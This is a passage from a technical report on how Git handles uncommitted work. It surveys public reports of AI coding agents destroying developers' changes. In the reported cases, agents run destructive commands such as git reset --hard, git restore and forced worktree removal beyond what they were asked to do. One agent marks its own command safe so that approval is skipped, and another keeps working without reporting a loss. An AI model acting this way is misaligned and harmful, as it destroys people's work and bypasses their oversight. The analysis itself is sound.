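*CONTRA* (2026) reports that the method from *Ask or Assume?* still misses many necessary questions. Its own method looks broadly for possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change how the code behaves. With at most five questions per task, it had the best combined score for asking the right questions and avoiding needless ones with all four agents tested. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands. The researchers were testing their own method, so independent results would be more convincing, but the filter is a good rule for a coding agent. An agent following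 it would ask whether failed exports should return JSON or plain text, but wouldn't ask "Shall I continue?"

An agent may also recognize that it needs help and still not ask for it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles that only someone outside could remove. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent had gathered enough evidence to know it, but about a third of these runs continued until they used up their budget. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Giving the agents a tool to request help cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 percent.

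Gloaguen and colleagues found something similar. In both studies, agents often had the information they needed but acted on it much more reliably once they had an explicit way to stop. Neither study tested whether an agent asks before discarding a developer's uncommitted work. But a harness designed to get agents to ask in that situation should probably provide a tool for asking and count a well-founded question as a successful outcome.

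## Why uncommitted work is poorly protected

If an agent discards something the developer wanted, the chance of getting it back depends mostly on whether Git ever stored it. Git protects commits very well, but it keeps no copy of half-written error-handling code that nobody has staged.

### What Git keeps at each stage

Until the developer stages the route in `src/api.py`, the only copy is the file on disk. `git add` puts a second copy in the object database as a blob, an object that holds content but no file name. `git commit` then stores a snapshot that connects the blob to its path, and the reflog records that the branch has moved. `git push` sends the commit to a server such as GitHub, where the host's backups also cover it.

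| State of the work | Content in the object database | In the reflog of HEAD | Sent by an ordinary `git push` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | yes | yes | yes |
| Stash entry | yes | no, the stash has its own log | no |
| Staged change | yes | no | no |
| Unstaged edit | no | no | no |
| Untracked or ignored file | no | no | no |

A stash entry is a commit, but an ordinary push doesn't upload it. According to Git's manual page, `git stash export` can turn entries into a chain of commits that a developer can push, but the developer has to remember to do this before the laptop fails.

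The reflog can restore only commits, though people often claim it can restore anything. If an agent removes two bad commits with `git reset --hard HEAD~2`, the reflog still lists them, and Git also saves the old tip of the branch as `ORIG_HEAD`, so the developer can easily return to it. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the branch's current tip no longer leads back to the commit.

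But the reflog can't recover the half-written error branch, because it was never committed. Running `git reset --hard HEAD@{1}` to get it back restores only the two commits and overwrites anything the developer has edited since.

### What each command removes

Suppose someone runs each of these commands from the repository's top directory, starting each time with the export work in its original state. In that state, the route and the edit to `src/export.py` are staged, the error branch and debug print are unstaged, and the test file and notes are untracked.

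| Command | What disappears from disk | What stays on disk | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore .` or `git checkout -- .` | error branch, debug print | route, edit to `src/export.py`, test file, notes | not possible through Git |
| `git checkout HEAD -- .` | route, edit to `src/export.py`, error branch, debug print | test file, notes | `git fsck` for the route and the edit to `src/export.py`; nothing for the rest |
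| `git reset --hard` | route, edit to `src/export.py`, error branch, debug print | test file, notes | `git fsck` for the route and the edit to `src/export.py`; nothing for the rest |
| `git stash` | route, edit to `src/export.py`, error branch, debug print | test file, notes | `git stash pop --index` |
| `git stash -u` | all of the developer's changes | ignored files | `git stash pop --index` |
| `git clean -fd` | test file, notes | all changes to tracked files | not possible through Git |

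`git restore .` and `git checkout -- .` do the same thing here. According to Git's manual page for `git restore`, the command restores files from the index unless the user names another source, so staged changes survive. `git checkout HEAD -- .` uses the last commit as the source and overwrites both the index and the working tree, so staged changes are lost from both.

In this example, `git restore .` does as much permanent damage as `git reset --hard`, which has the worst reputation of these commands. Both permanently remove the error branch and the debug print. The reset also removes the route and the edit to `src/export.py`, but those can be recovered because Git stored them when the developer staged them. A rule that forbids `git reset --hard` and allows `git restore .` would therefore protect only the recoverable changes.

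Every Git command that discards edits to tracked files does so without confirmation. This fits Git's guide to `git reset`, which describes the index as the proposed next commit and the working directory as a "sandbox". The behavior suits a person who wants to throw away an experiment, but not an agent that hasn't checked whose work it would be discarding.

`git clean` deletes untracked files, which the other commands mostly leave alone. Git's manual page says that `-d` makes it enter untracked directories, but `git clean -f` would be enough to delete both files here, because `notes.txt` is in the top directory and `tests/` already contains tracked files. Git never stored either file, so `git fsck` can't find them.

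The table shows untracked files surviving `git reset --hard`, but they may not survive if the reset moves to a different commit. According to an older version of Git's manual, the command deletes untracked files that are in the way of tracked ones. For example, if a developer has an untracked `notes.txt` and `main` contains a committed file with the same name, `git reset --hard main` would replace the untracked file with the committed one, and Git would have no copy of the developer's notes.

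### Staging can expose a new file

A developer might not expect that staging a new file with `git add` exposes it to deletion by `git reset --hard`. Git keeps a copy of the staged file, but it also starts tracking the file, and according to its manual page, `git reset --hard` removes tracked files that aren't in the target commit. If the developer stages a new file, `tests/test_export.py`, and an agent then runs `git reset --hard`, the file disappears from disk, where it would have remained if left untracked.

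By contrast, `git clean -fd` deletes the untracked test file but leaves the staged one. A plain `git stash` leaves the untracked file on disk and stashes the staged one with the rest of the work.

Two commands that look equivalent also treat a new staged file differently. `git checkout HEAD -- .` leaves the file in place, because by default `git checkout` doesn't remove files when it restores paths. `git restore --source=HEAD --staged --worktree .` deletes it, because `git restore` removes tracked files that the source doesn't contain. The two commands have the same effect on a file that already exists in HEAD, which is the example the manual uses when it presents them as equivalent.

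A new file is least protected after `git add --intent-to-add`. Git then tracks the file, so a hard reset can delete it, but Git hasn't stored its content, so there is no blob to recover.

### What a stash can lose

Suppose an agent wants to know whether the older tests passed before the developer began the export. It runs `git stash`, runs those tests, and then runs `git stash pop`. All the code returns to disk, but `git status --short` now prints:

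```
 M src/api.py
 M src/auth.py
 M src/export.py
?? notes.txt
?? tests/test_export.py
```

Before the stash, the status of `src/api.py` was `MM`, meaning it had both staged and unstaged changes. Now the route and the unfinished error branch are a single unstaged change, and the status no longer shows that `src/export.py` was more finished than the debug print. The agent has kept every line but lost the best evidence of which lines the developer considered ready. If the developer now runs `git commit`, Git will report that nothing is staged.

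Unless the user adds `--index`, `git stash pop` restores only the files. It doesn't put the developer's staged versions back in the index, even though Git saved them in the stash entry's second parent.

It can also lose text. In an earlier example, the developer staged a timeout of 30 seconds, meaning to commit it, and then temporarily set it to one second in the working tree. After a plain pop, the file contains the temporary value and the index contains the version from HEAD, so the 30-second value is in neither. Running `git reset` without options would also remove that value from the index, even though the command leaves every file on disk unchanged.

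An agent that notices its mistake soon enough can repair it. After a successful pop, Git prints the identifier of the entry it has dropped. The following command copies the staged versions from that entry's second parent back into the index and leaves the files on disk alone:

```
git restore --source=<id>^2 --staged src/api.py src/export.py
```

`git stash apply --index` is safer than a plain `git stash pop` because it tries to restore the index and keeps the entry in the stash. The `--index` option can fail if the changes conflict with newer work. If a pop causes a conflict, the entry also stays in the stash, so the developer can try again.

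An agent should run `git stash show -p -u` before it drops an entry that looks redundant. Without `-u`, the command leaves out untracked files by default, even if someone saved them in the entry with `git stash -u`. The test file and the notes would be missing from the output, and the agent could conclude that the entry held only changes it had already restored.

According to the manual, the normal safety mechanisms can't recover dropped stash entries, but a command may find them by listing commits that nothing refers to any more and searching for "WIP" in their messages. This search can miss entries the developer gave a custom message, which may not contain "WIP". Once the developer has an entry's identifier, `git stash apply --index <id>` can restore it as though it were still in the list.

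### Recovering a staged file

Suppose the developer stages `tests/test_export.py`, adds one more assertion without staging it, and then an agent runs `git reset --hard`. The file is no longer on disk or in the index, but its staged content is still in the object database. These commands find it and write it back (the identifiers are invented and shortened):

```
$ git fsck --lost-found
dangling blob 3e9b41
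dangling blob 7c02da
dangling blob d815f6
$ grep -l "def test_" .git/lost-found/other/*
.git/lost-found/other/7c02da
$ git show 7c02da > tests/test_export.py
```

`git fsck` checks the object database. A dangling blob is one that no commit, index entry or other object refers to. The three here are the staged versions of the test file, `src/api.py` and `src/export.py`. The reset removed the index entries that contained their file names, so the developer has to recognize each file by its content.

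The `--lost-found` option writes the content of each dangling blob to a file in `.git/lost-found/other`. It used to write only the blobs' identifiers. Johannes Schindelin explains in the Git commit message for the change that running `grep` over the files is much nicer than writing a loop over their names.

The recovered test file lacks the last assertion, because the developer added it after staging. The same steps recover the route and the edit to `src/export.py`. For those two files, it is better to write the recovered text to a new file first and compare it with the original, since the agent may have added other work to the originals after the reset. The error branch and the debug print are not in any of the blobs.

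A real repository may list hundreds of dangling blobs, because each time a developer edits a file and stages it again, the previous staged version can remain in the database with nothing referring to it. These extra blobs make the search slower, but if an agent ran `git add src/api.py` and replaced the version the developer had staged, they probably include the earlier version, which the agent can then restore.

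Git's garbage collection, `git gc`, deletes objects that nothing refers to, by default once they are more than two weeks old. Git measures age from when it last wrote the object, not from when the work was lost. If the developer staged a file a month ago and an agent resets today, the next garbage collection may delete the staged content.

Some ordinary Git commands start garbage collection automatically once the repository contains more than about 6,700 loose objects (ones Git has not yet packed together), so lost content in a quiet repository can survive well past two weeks. A developer can change the period with `gc.pruneExpire`. Setting it to `never` stops the deletion, and setting it to `now` removes the grace period. Running `git prune` by hand deletes lost content without the two-week wait, so an agent that has just lost staged work should look for it before cleaning up the repository.

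### Where Git refuses to overwrite changes

Git gives uncommitted work some protection, mostly in commands that aren't mainly meant to discard it. For example, `git switch main` stops with an error instead of overwriting a developer's edits to `src/api.py` if that file differs between `feature/csv-export` and `main`. Git compares whole files, so it refuses even if the developer and `main` changed different lines.

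| Operation | When Git refuses | How a user gets past the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| `git switch` or `git checkout` to another branch | the switch would overwrite uncommitted changes | `-f`, or `--discard-changes` with `git switch` |
| `git reset --keep <commit>` | a file that differs between HEAD and the commit has local changes | no flag, but `git reset --hard <commit>` goes ahead |
| `git worktree remove` | the linked worktree has modified tracked files or untracked files | `--force` |
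| `git clean` | the user gives neither `-f` nor `-n` | `-f`, or setting `clean.requireForce` to `false` |

An agent should treat such a refusal as information about the developer's work, because it means that a file the agent was about to overwrite contains uncommitted changes. Adding `-f` lets the agent switch to `main`, but Git then discards those changes by resetting the index and working tree to match that branch. `git checkout -f` also deletes untracked files that are in the way.

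The `-m` option for switching branches tries to carry uncommitted changes over to the new branch. Git's manual pages describe it differently, apparently because the behavior changed between versions. According to the `git checkout` page, Git merges the developer's edits into the new branch, and staged changes may be lost. According to the `git switch` page, Git stashes the conflicting changes and reapplies them as unstaged changes after the switch, keeping the stash entry if they don't apply cleanly.

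The refusal does not cover ignored files either. When switching branches, Git silently overwrites an ignored file if the new branch has a tracked file at the same path. Suppose the developer keeps database settings in `config/local.json`, which the feature branch ignores but an old branch still tracks. Switching to the old branch replaces the developer's settings with the committed version. `git checkout --no-overwrite-ignore` makes Git cancel the switch instead.

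Whether `git checkout` protects uncommitted edits depends on how it is used. `git checkout main` stops if it would overwrite them, but `git checkout -- src/api.py` is meant to overwrite edits to that file and does so without checking. An agent that has seen the first form fail safely therefore can't assume that `git checkout` is always safe on a dirty working tree.

`git reset --merge` is even easier to misjudge. It is mainly for getting out of a conflicted merge, and according to Git's manual, it keeps changes the user has not added to the index. In the original example, it refuses to run because `src/api.py` has both staged and unstaged changes. But if the developer deletes the error branch, only the staged route remains in that file. The tables in the manual page show that the command then discards the route and the edit to `src/export.py`, both of which are finished, and keeps the debug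 print, which the developer was probably going to delete.

Linked worktrees have a similar gap. `git worktree remove` refuses to delete a worktree that has untracked files, but it doesn't check for ignored files, so it deletes an ignored settings file along with an otherwise clean worktree. An agent that removes the directory with `rm -rf` bypasses the check. Git still has its own record of the worktree, including the index, which garbage collection doesn't remove for three months by default. Staged work may be recoverable from that record, but unstaged work is deleted with the directory.

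### Hooks and accidental copies

Git can run scripts called hooks at fixed points in an operation, such as before a commit, a rebase or a push. It has no hook that runs before `git reset`, `git restore` or `git clean`. Developers sometimes suggest adding a check with a `pre-reset` hook, but Git never runs a script placed at `.git/hooks/pre-reset`. The `post-checkout` hook exists, but it runs after the checkout has changed the files. A check that stops these commands has to come from outside Git, for example from the harness.

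When Git has no copy, another program may have one. VS Code and JetBrains IDEs keep a local history of files, separate from Git, which may contain the error branch as the developer last saved it. If the file is still open in an editor, undo may also bring back the text from before the reset. Both are worth trying before anyone closes the editor.

Editor history is an unreliable backup, though. The work may be missing from it if the developer wrote the code in another program, the history has reached its size limit, or the work was on a remote machine. It also tends to cover files that someone opened and saved in the editor, so it may not include a data file that a script produced.

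The agent's session may contain another copy. If the agent ran `git diff` before the reset, the output includes the error branch and the debug print, and the agent can restore them from it. If it also read `notes.txt`, it can recreate that file too. The agent can recover only what it read, and only while the text is still in its context or in a saved transcript. Some harnesses save checkpoints, which are more dependable than the conversation.

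## Reported cases of agents discarding uncommitted work

Coding agents have discarded uncommitted work while committing other files, undoing their own mistakes, synchronizing two machines or tidying up a repository. The people who lost the work wrote most of the public accounts, usually on the toolmakers' forums and issue trackers. In some threads, company staff confirmed part of the account. Whether the developer could recover the work depended largely on which command the agent had run.

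### Restore and checkout

An agent only has to leave a file unstaged to keep it out of a commit. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a Cursor user with ten edited files gave the agent the output of `git status` and told it not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography, `Biblio/ref.bib`, and several new entries disappeared.

The user had never committed the entries and couldn't find them in Cursor's file history either. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed from a screenshot that the agent had run `git restore` and called the problem a known issue, so there is little doubt about what happened. One reply argued that this wasn't a bug, because the command had executed successfully. Git did work as intended, but the agent should not have run the command, since the instruction concerned only the commit.

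*Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics (how can an AI Panic)* describes an agent in Antigravity, Google's AI coding environment, that ran `git checkout` to remove bad code it had generated. The command also wiped the user's uncommitted edits to three files of an Android-style media project, including `CodecLooper.kt`. According to the agent, it had marked the command as safe to run automatically, so the user never saw the usual request for approval.

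The agent then claimed to have the exact diffs of the lost work in its conversation, and offered to restore the code or print it for the user to copy. In the posted conversation, the user asks about a refund and doesn't accept the offer. If the claim was true, the work was probably recoverable, and the agent had read the user's edits shortly before deleting them. The only evidence for this is the user's copy of the conversation, which nobody from Google confirms in the thread.

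### Stash

A stash keeps a copy of the changes it removes, but removing them can still do harm. In *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, Kunze (2026) describes an incident on a remote Raspberry Pi, a small computer that ran his application from a Git repository. He knows little about Git and leaves it to Cursor. A push from his Windows PC had failed because the Pi's working tree was dirty, so he asked the agent to "git and sync".

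The working tree on the Pi contained edited and deleted tracked files, stray copies, and several untracked credential files that the application needed to run. The agent logged in over SSH and ran `git stash push -u`, which removed these changes and untracked files from the working tree. The push then succeeded and the two machines matched, as Kunze had asked, but the credential files were no longer where the application would look for them.

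A stash without `-u` would have left the credentials in place. People often keep credentials out of Git on purpose, but nobody had added an ignore rule for them in this repository. Kunze points out that with such a rule, the command the agent ran would also have left them in place.

Kunze calls the files deleted, but a member of Cursor's staff replied that the stash should still hold them. The simplest suggestion, `git stash apply`, would also have brought back the edits that had blocked the push. The other suggestion avoids this by copying out one file at a time:

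```
git show stash@{0}^3:<path> > <path>
```

The `^3` selects the stash entry's third parent, where Git keeps the untracked files. Kunze doesn't report whether he recovered the credentials. The loss was probably temporary if nobody dropped the entry. If someone did, the usual search for "WIP" among dropped entries would have missed it, because the agent had given it a custom message.

### Reset

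An agent can run a destructive command even when the user has only asked a question. *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`* describes a Cursor user who asked for the right syntax for a colleague's Git problem. The agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the `git fetch` command the user needed, but then ran `git reset --hard origin/main` in the user's own repository and discarded hours of work.

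Auto-run was on, so Cursor's agent could execute terminal commands without asking. The user recalled once writing something like "Do not run destructive commands" in a settings box that had since disappeared. The incident involved Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models, but later reports describe similar losses.

Prejsnar (2026) reports in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* that he had a large amount of uncommitted work in a Java application when he asked Cursor to carry out a long refactoring plan and not stop until it was done. The main agent started several subagents, each handling part of the task. They edited overlapping sets of files in the same directory and overwrote each other's changes.

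The attempt to recover made matters worse. The uncommitted feature work disappeared, along with policy files for AI tools that Prejsnar had never committed. He writes that `git reset --hard` and cleanup in the style of `git clean` "were reported", but doesn't say who reported them. If the policy files were untracked, a hard reset to the current commit would have left them in place, so their loss suggests that a `git clean` also ran, or that one of the agents deleted or overwrote them directly.

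The agent then started rewriting the lost code instead of stopping to report the loss. This used up tokens and put new versions of the files on disk where Prejsnar might have wanted to restore the old ones.

In reply, a Cursor staff member blamed auto-run and the lack of coordination between subagents sharing one working tree. The staff member accepted that the destructive commands ran but cited no log of them. They also warned that Git usually can't recover work lost this way and suggested trying the editor's own file history. Prejsnar doesn't report whether that worked.

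### Selecting changes for a pull request

In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, the user had about 20 changed files and wanted a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of commits) containing only the interface changes. Composer 2, the model running in Cursor, produced the pull request correctly, but the remaining changes were gone. The user estimated that these were three quarters of the progress from that conversation.

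The estimate suggests that the agent had written much of the lost code earlier in the same conversation, and the user had evidently meant to keep it. An agent that treats all the code it wrote as safe to discard could therefore cause the same loss without deleting anything the user wrote by hand.

When the user asked whether the wording of the request was to blame, a member of Cursor's staff said it wasn't, and that the agent should have stashed the other changes or saved them on a backup branch. The staff member didn't say which command the agent had run. If it had run `git stash` and not restored the entry, the user could have recovered the work with one command. If it had run `git restore`, Git would have had no copy of the unstaged edits.

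The staff member first suggested finding the state before the commit in the reflog and checking out its files. This can't restore work that was never committed, and it would overwrite any newer edits to the same files. The other suggestions were better: looking in the stash, searching for dangling objects, and checking the editor's local history. By then the user had found a different solution they preferred, so nobody found out whether the original work still existed.

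### Forced removal of linked worktrees

In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes losing work in many worktrees at once. Gaubert, a developer at Mergify, which makes tools for testing and merging code, used Claude Code with a separate linked worktree for each task. Over a few weeks he accumulated about 30 of them, several with uncommitted work.

One worktree's directory no longer existed, but Git still had a record of it with `main` checked out, which stopped him from switching to `main` elsewhere. He asked the agent to remove the stale worktree, and it did so with `git worktree remove --force`. It then offered, unprompted, to remove the others he no longer needed.

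Gaubert answered, "Yeah go ahead." He expected the agent to work out which worktrees were stale and perhaps show him a list. The agent instead ran a loop that removed every worktree in the directory, using `--force` on each.

The same loop without the flag would have deleted the clean worktrees and kept the ones with unfinished work, which is fairly close to what Gaubert wanted. He thinks the agent carried the flag over from the first removal, which could not lose any work because the directory was already gone.

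The agent correctly reassured him that the branches still existed, but they contained only his commits. There was no stash entry, and the reflog didn't help. Gaubert doesn't mention searching for dangling blobs, which might have recovered anything he had staged.

He accepts part of the blame. Claude Code displays a command before running it, but after weeks of good results he had been approving commands without reading them. His first-hand account includes both the exchange and the loop, so a reader can check how the agent got from the request to the loss, which few of the other reports allow.

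### Other reports about Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's issue tracker contains more cases. Yurukusa summarizes issues 17190 and 22638 in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* and adds issue 37888 in *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters*.

| Issue | Command | Circumstances | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17190 | `git reset --hard` | the user wanted to compare a file with its previous version | four to six hours of changes in several files |
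| 22638 | `git stash drop` | the project's written instructions forbade the command | three days of work |
| 37888 | `git checkout --` or `git restore` | the user had edited the files by hand | edits to more than 30 files |

A search for dangling commits might still have found the dropped stash entry. In issue 17190, the agent could have made the comparison with `git show`, which changes nothing.

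Yurukusa offers a safety kit for Claude Code and so has an interest in making the danger look serious. Second-hand accounts can also disagree about basic facts. StudioMeyer, a site with tutorials for Claude users, dates issue 17190 to January 2026 and names Jeff Kelling as the reporter. It uses the case to illustrate what can happen when someone tells Claude to undo something, whereas in Yurukusa's version the user only wanted to see an old file. The difference matters because a vague request to undo something gives an agent some reason to change files, while a request to look at one does not.

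*Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, describes three later reports, filed by unrelated people between April 25 and May 8, 2026. The three people used different versions of Claude Code, on Windows and macOS, so a fault in one release or one person's setup is unlikely to explain all three incidents.

Codex users have complained about related behavior, including the forum user who found that Codex CLI restored files changed during its session. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a different failure, in which the agent deleted files outside the project directory. One person in that thread claims to have lost 1.5 terabytes, but the failure has little to do with how an agent interprets a dirty working tree.

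### A stash that the agent apparently didn't run

A harness, an editor or a script can also change the working tree, although the reports so far blame a command chosen by an agent. *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Razumovskiy, 2026) investigates such a case in detail. About two and a half hours into a Cursor session, all of Razumovskiy's uncommitted changes disappeared from disk, and the agent continued working on the clean files without detecting the loss.

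The logs show that the event took place within a few seconds on March 28, 2026. The editor's Git extension still detected a dirty working tree at 22:05:07. Git created a stash entry at 22:05:10, and the reflog recorded a reset to HEAD one second later. The working tree was clean by 22:05:12. The stash entry contained changes to 45 files, with 641 lines added and 183 deleted.

Razumovskiy assumed the stash and the reset were separate operations. A plain `git stash` could account for both, because it performs a reset that appears in the reflog. Git also recorded the entry's author as "git stash", a placeholder it uses when no user name is configured, so the command may have come from a program running without his usual Git settings.

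At that moment the agent was only reading and searching files to trace an unrelated bug. According to the logs, it had edited nothing for 59 seconds and had no terminal commands or subagents running. Razumovskiy also tested whether Cursor stashes changes when it summarizes a long conversation. He edited 13 files and filled the context until Cursor summarized it, and no stash entry appeared.

A member of Cursor's staff said that checkpoints are separate from Git and don't use `git stash` or `git reset`. They thought the likely cause was a bug in an internal workspace operation, which the thread doesn't identify, and passed the evidence to Cursor's engineers. Razumovskiy recovered his work because he found the stash entry in time. After someone had dropped the entry, he could still find its commit with `git fsck` and give the staff the details.

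He also wrote a rule requiring his agents to refuse all work while any stash entry exists. In the rule, he blamed Cursor's checkpoints for the stash, although the staff member had said that checkpoints weren't involved. An agent that read the rule would have taken this mistaken explanation for fact.

### The withdrawn Claude Code report

A careful investigation in issue 40710 of Claude Code's tracker blamed the wrong program for discarding uncommitted work. In late March 2026, a developer reported there that Claude Code fetched from the remote repository every ten minutes and ran `git reset --hard origin/main`, which wiped uncommitted changes to tracked files. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, called the evidence thorough and treated the matter as settled.

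| Evidence | What it supported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| more than 95 reflog entries at ten-minute intervals | something reset the repository on a timer | which program did it |
| an edited file reverted when the timer ran out | the resets discarded uncommitted work | which program did it |
| lock files appeared in `.git/refs/` at the same time | a program was updating the repository's references | which program did it |
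| monitoring found no separate Git process | the resets might come from inside Claude Code | whether a Git command had run too briefly to be seen |
| Claude Code's program file contained functions for fetching | Claude Code could fetch from a remote | whether it ever ran the reset |

The issue's author later withdrew the accusation against Claude Code. The resets and the lost changes were real, but a tool he had built and was testing on the same machine had caused them. Each time the tool checked the remote repository, it reset the local directory to match.

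Bob had noted that the resets did not affect linked worktrees, and recommended using them as a workaround. The real cause explains this equally well, because the tool was pointed at one directory. A simpler test would have been to close Claude Code for ten minutes and see whether the resets continued. Zhang presents the case in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* as a lesson in how hard it is to diagnose silent data loss.

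Razumovskiy's case has a similar gap. His logs make it unlikely that the agent chose to run the stash, but they don't rule out another program on his computer. The reply from Cursor's staff raises the likelihood of an editor bug. However, the stash happened only once, so he couldn't close the editor and see whether it happened again, as the person who filed issue 40710 could have.

Sometimes the harness is plainly the cause. In *Bug Report*, an Antigravity user pressed the button that returns the project to an earlier point in the conversation, and the feature deleted files it should have restored to their older content. This happened twice in one day, but the user had everything in Git and lost nothing permanently.

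The developer and the agents can also share responsibility. The developer in *claude code ate my repo* had ten Claude Code sessions running Git commands in one repository at the same time. He had also set up scripts to stage and commit the agents' work automatically, including one that ran `git add` after every edit. At some point in a four-minute window, the index was damaged or went missing, and the next `git add` created a new one containing a single file.

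A plain commit from that index would record every other file in the project as deleted. The author attributes this to two sessions colliding while Git was replacing the index file, which is plausible but is his reconstruction. No agent had to choose a destructive command for this to happen. Each script was sensible by itself, and the Git commands were too, as far as the account shows.

### Recurring causes

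When an agent did run the destructive command, it was often clearing the working tree as a shortcut. On Kunze's Raspberry Pi, the push needed a clean tree, and stashing everything was the quickest way to get one. In Gaubert's case, the agent measured cleanup by how many worktrees it could remove. In each case, the agent could easily check that the push had gone through or the directories were gone, but it had no comparable way to tell whether the developer still needed what it had removed.

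Agents also discard someone else's edits when they undo their own by reverting a whole file that contains both. The Antigravity agent appears to have done this. Claude Opus 4.8 used the same kind of command in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, so the behavior isn't limited to models that perform poorly.

The reset in Prejsnar's repository was probably the same error on a larger scale. A hard reset would have been a reasonable way to clean up after the subagents if they had started from a clean tree. His tree already had uncommitted changes, so the last commit was older than the state he wanted to return to.

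In the bibliography and pull request cases, the agent seems to have assumed that changes left out of the commit were unwanted. But an instruction to leave a change out is, if anything, evidence that the developer knows about it and plans to deal with it later.

Other agents took action when they were only asked for information. The Cursor user who wanted Git syntax had not asked for a change to any repository. In Yurukusa's version of issue 17190, the agent only needed to display an old file, but it returned the whole working tree to an earlier state to get it. The agent may have run a command that was correct for a task nobody had requested, such as making a local branch match the remote one.

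All of these causes are inferences from what the user asked and what the agent ran, and they can overlap. The pull request case is the weakest example because the command is unknown. The agent could have stashed the changes and forgotten to restore them, rather than misread what the user wanted.

### Why the reports give no rate

People file bug reports when an agent destroys their work, but seldom when it leaves the work alone. The reported cases are therefore a small, self-selected sample of sessions, and nobody knows in how many others an agent could have discarded something but didn't. Three reports in two weeks could mean a serious problem in a tool with a few thousand users or a rare one in a tool with millions.

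The number of reports could also understate the losses. Some developers never notice that an untracked file is missing. Others notice weeks later and don't connect it with the agent, or assume they deleted the work themselves. Cursor's staff called destructive Git commands a known issue in more than one thread but gave no figures.

These reports are also a poor basis for comparing products. Most of the detailed cases here involve Cursor, which has a public forum and a bug report template with fields for the version, the model and the steps to reproduce the bug. A product whose users complain in private could have the same failure rate and no visible reports. OpenAI's tests with simulated user edits use the same kind of task for every model, but they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use either.

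Many reports leave out the details needed to explain the loss. *Antigravity deleted 1900 lines of code before committed to git* is reasonable evidence that someone lost work, but almost no evidence of why. The user says that uncommitted code disappeared and complains about the product's usage limits, but doesn't include the request they made or any command the agent ran. The agent may have run `git checkout`, rewritten the file badly or deleted it.

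Longer reports aren't always more reliable. Razumovskiy says that Cursor itself collected the debugging information he posted. Kunze's report cites as its source a transcript that "may be this conversation", which suggests that an agent helped to write it. Prejsnar asks for a plugin that would let an AI file such reports for him. An agent can be very useful for searching logs, but a timeline it writes may contain guesses worded as confidently as the facts. In Razumovskiy's report, the reflog entry and the stash commit are strong evidence because anyone with the repository could check them.

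### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

After a loss, users often ask the agent what it did and why. The Antigravity agent answered that it had wrongly assumed the checkout was safe because it was trying to undo its bad code quickly. This answer may not describe its reasoning at the time, because a language model writes such explanations afterwards from the conversation and can produce a plausible motive even if that motive had no influence on the command.

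The rest of the exchange gives more reason for doubt. The agent first said that it took full responsibility. When the user asked what kind of responsibility that was, it agreed that the phrase was a "hollow platitude" coming from an AI. Its account of its own position changed within one reply, with only the user's objection in between. It also promised never again to mark such a command as safe, but a new session would start without that promise unless the user or the harness had saved it.

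An agent may also give an explanation that doesn't fit the facts. In *Source file deletion*, a Cursor user found that three source files had disappeared from a remote project. The agent suggested that a delayed operation had applied an old state of the files, and that something might have gone wrong with symlinks (files that point to other files). The user replied that there were no symlinks involved. The changes had already been committed, so the user could easily restore them, but the cause remained unknown.

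An agent's account of its actions can still be worth checking. If it names a command, the user can look for that command in the session's log and for its effects in the reflog. The Antigravity agent's offer to restore the three files was also easy to test, because it could either produce the missing code or not. An agent's motive can't be tested this way, so a developer who has just lost work will learn more by asking for the exact commands and any diffs still in the conversation than by asking why the agent acted.

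## Safeguards, and what they hide from the agent

A developer can protect uncommitted work by copying it, giving the agent a different directory, or blocking the commands that destroy it. A good safeguard preserves the work after a mistake and still lets the agent read it to find out what the developer is doing. A half-written CSV export, for example, would be safest where the agent can't reach it, but the agent couldn't learn from it there.

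Vaughan's *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* recommends running `git stash push --include-untracked` before starting Codex. The developer's work on the export is then safe in the stash, but the directory looks as if that work had never begun. An agent asked to "get the tests passing" finds no route, export tests or notes.

Vaughan's script for unattended runs avoids this by popping the stash before the agent starts, but a successful pop deletes the stash entry, so the script no longer has a copy of the developer's changes. If the tests fail, the script switches to `main`, deletes the branch it made and pops the stash again. By then the stash is empty or its top entry is older, unrelated work. The developer's changes are still on disk, mixed with the agent's.

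### Committing before the agent edits

Aider, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, commits any uncommitted changes in a file before editing it, then commits its own edit separately, according to Aider's *Git integration*. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, which compares the source code of several agents, adds that Aider checks only the files that are part of the chat.

In the example, Aider would commit `src/api.py` before finishing the error branch. The developer's half-written code would then be in the history, where a later `git reset --hard` couldn't destroy it. The debug print, the new test file and the notes would be no safer than before, unless Aider had to edit those files too.

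The two commits also record who wrote each change. Aider adds "(aider)" to the author's name when it commits its own changes, but only to the committer's name when it commits the developer's. `git blame` can therefore separate the developer's lines from the agent's.

But the first commit contains both the route and the half-written error branch, so Git no longer records that the developer had staged only the route. Undoing the commit doesn't restore that distinction, because `git reset --soft HEAD~1` leaves both parts staged and `git reset HEAD~1` leaves both unstaged.

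The commit message can also mislead a later agent. Aider has a model write it from the diffs and the chat. If the message is "feat: add CSV export endpoint", the next agent may conclude that the endpoint is finished and that the developer said so. Aider also skips pre-commit hooks by default, so a project's usual check for leftover debug code wouldn't run. A developer can turn the hooks on with `--git-commit-verify`, or stop these commits with `--no-dirty-commits`.

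Vaughan suggests a more drastic version for Codex, where a hook runs `git add -A` and commits everything before each file edit or shell command. In the example, the first commit would combine the route, the error branch, the debug print and the notes. Later commits would also mix the agent's edits with anything the developer had saved in the meantime. The commits would preserve every line that Git doesn't ignore, but an agent reading the history would have trouble telling the export changes from those for the login bug.

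### Hidden snapshots

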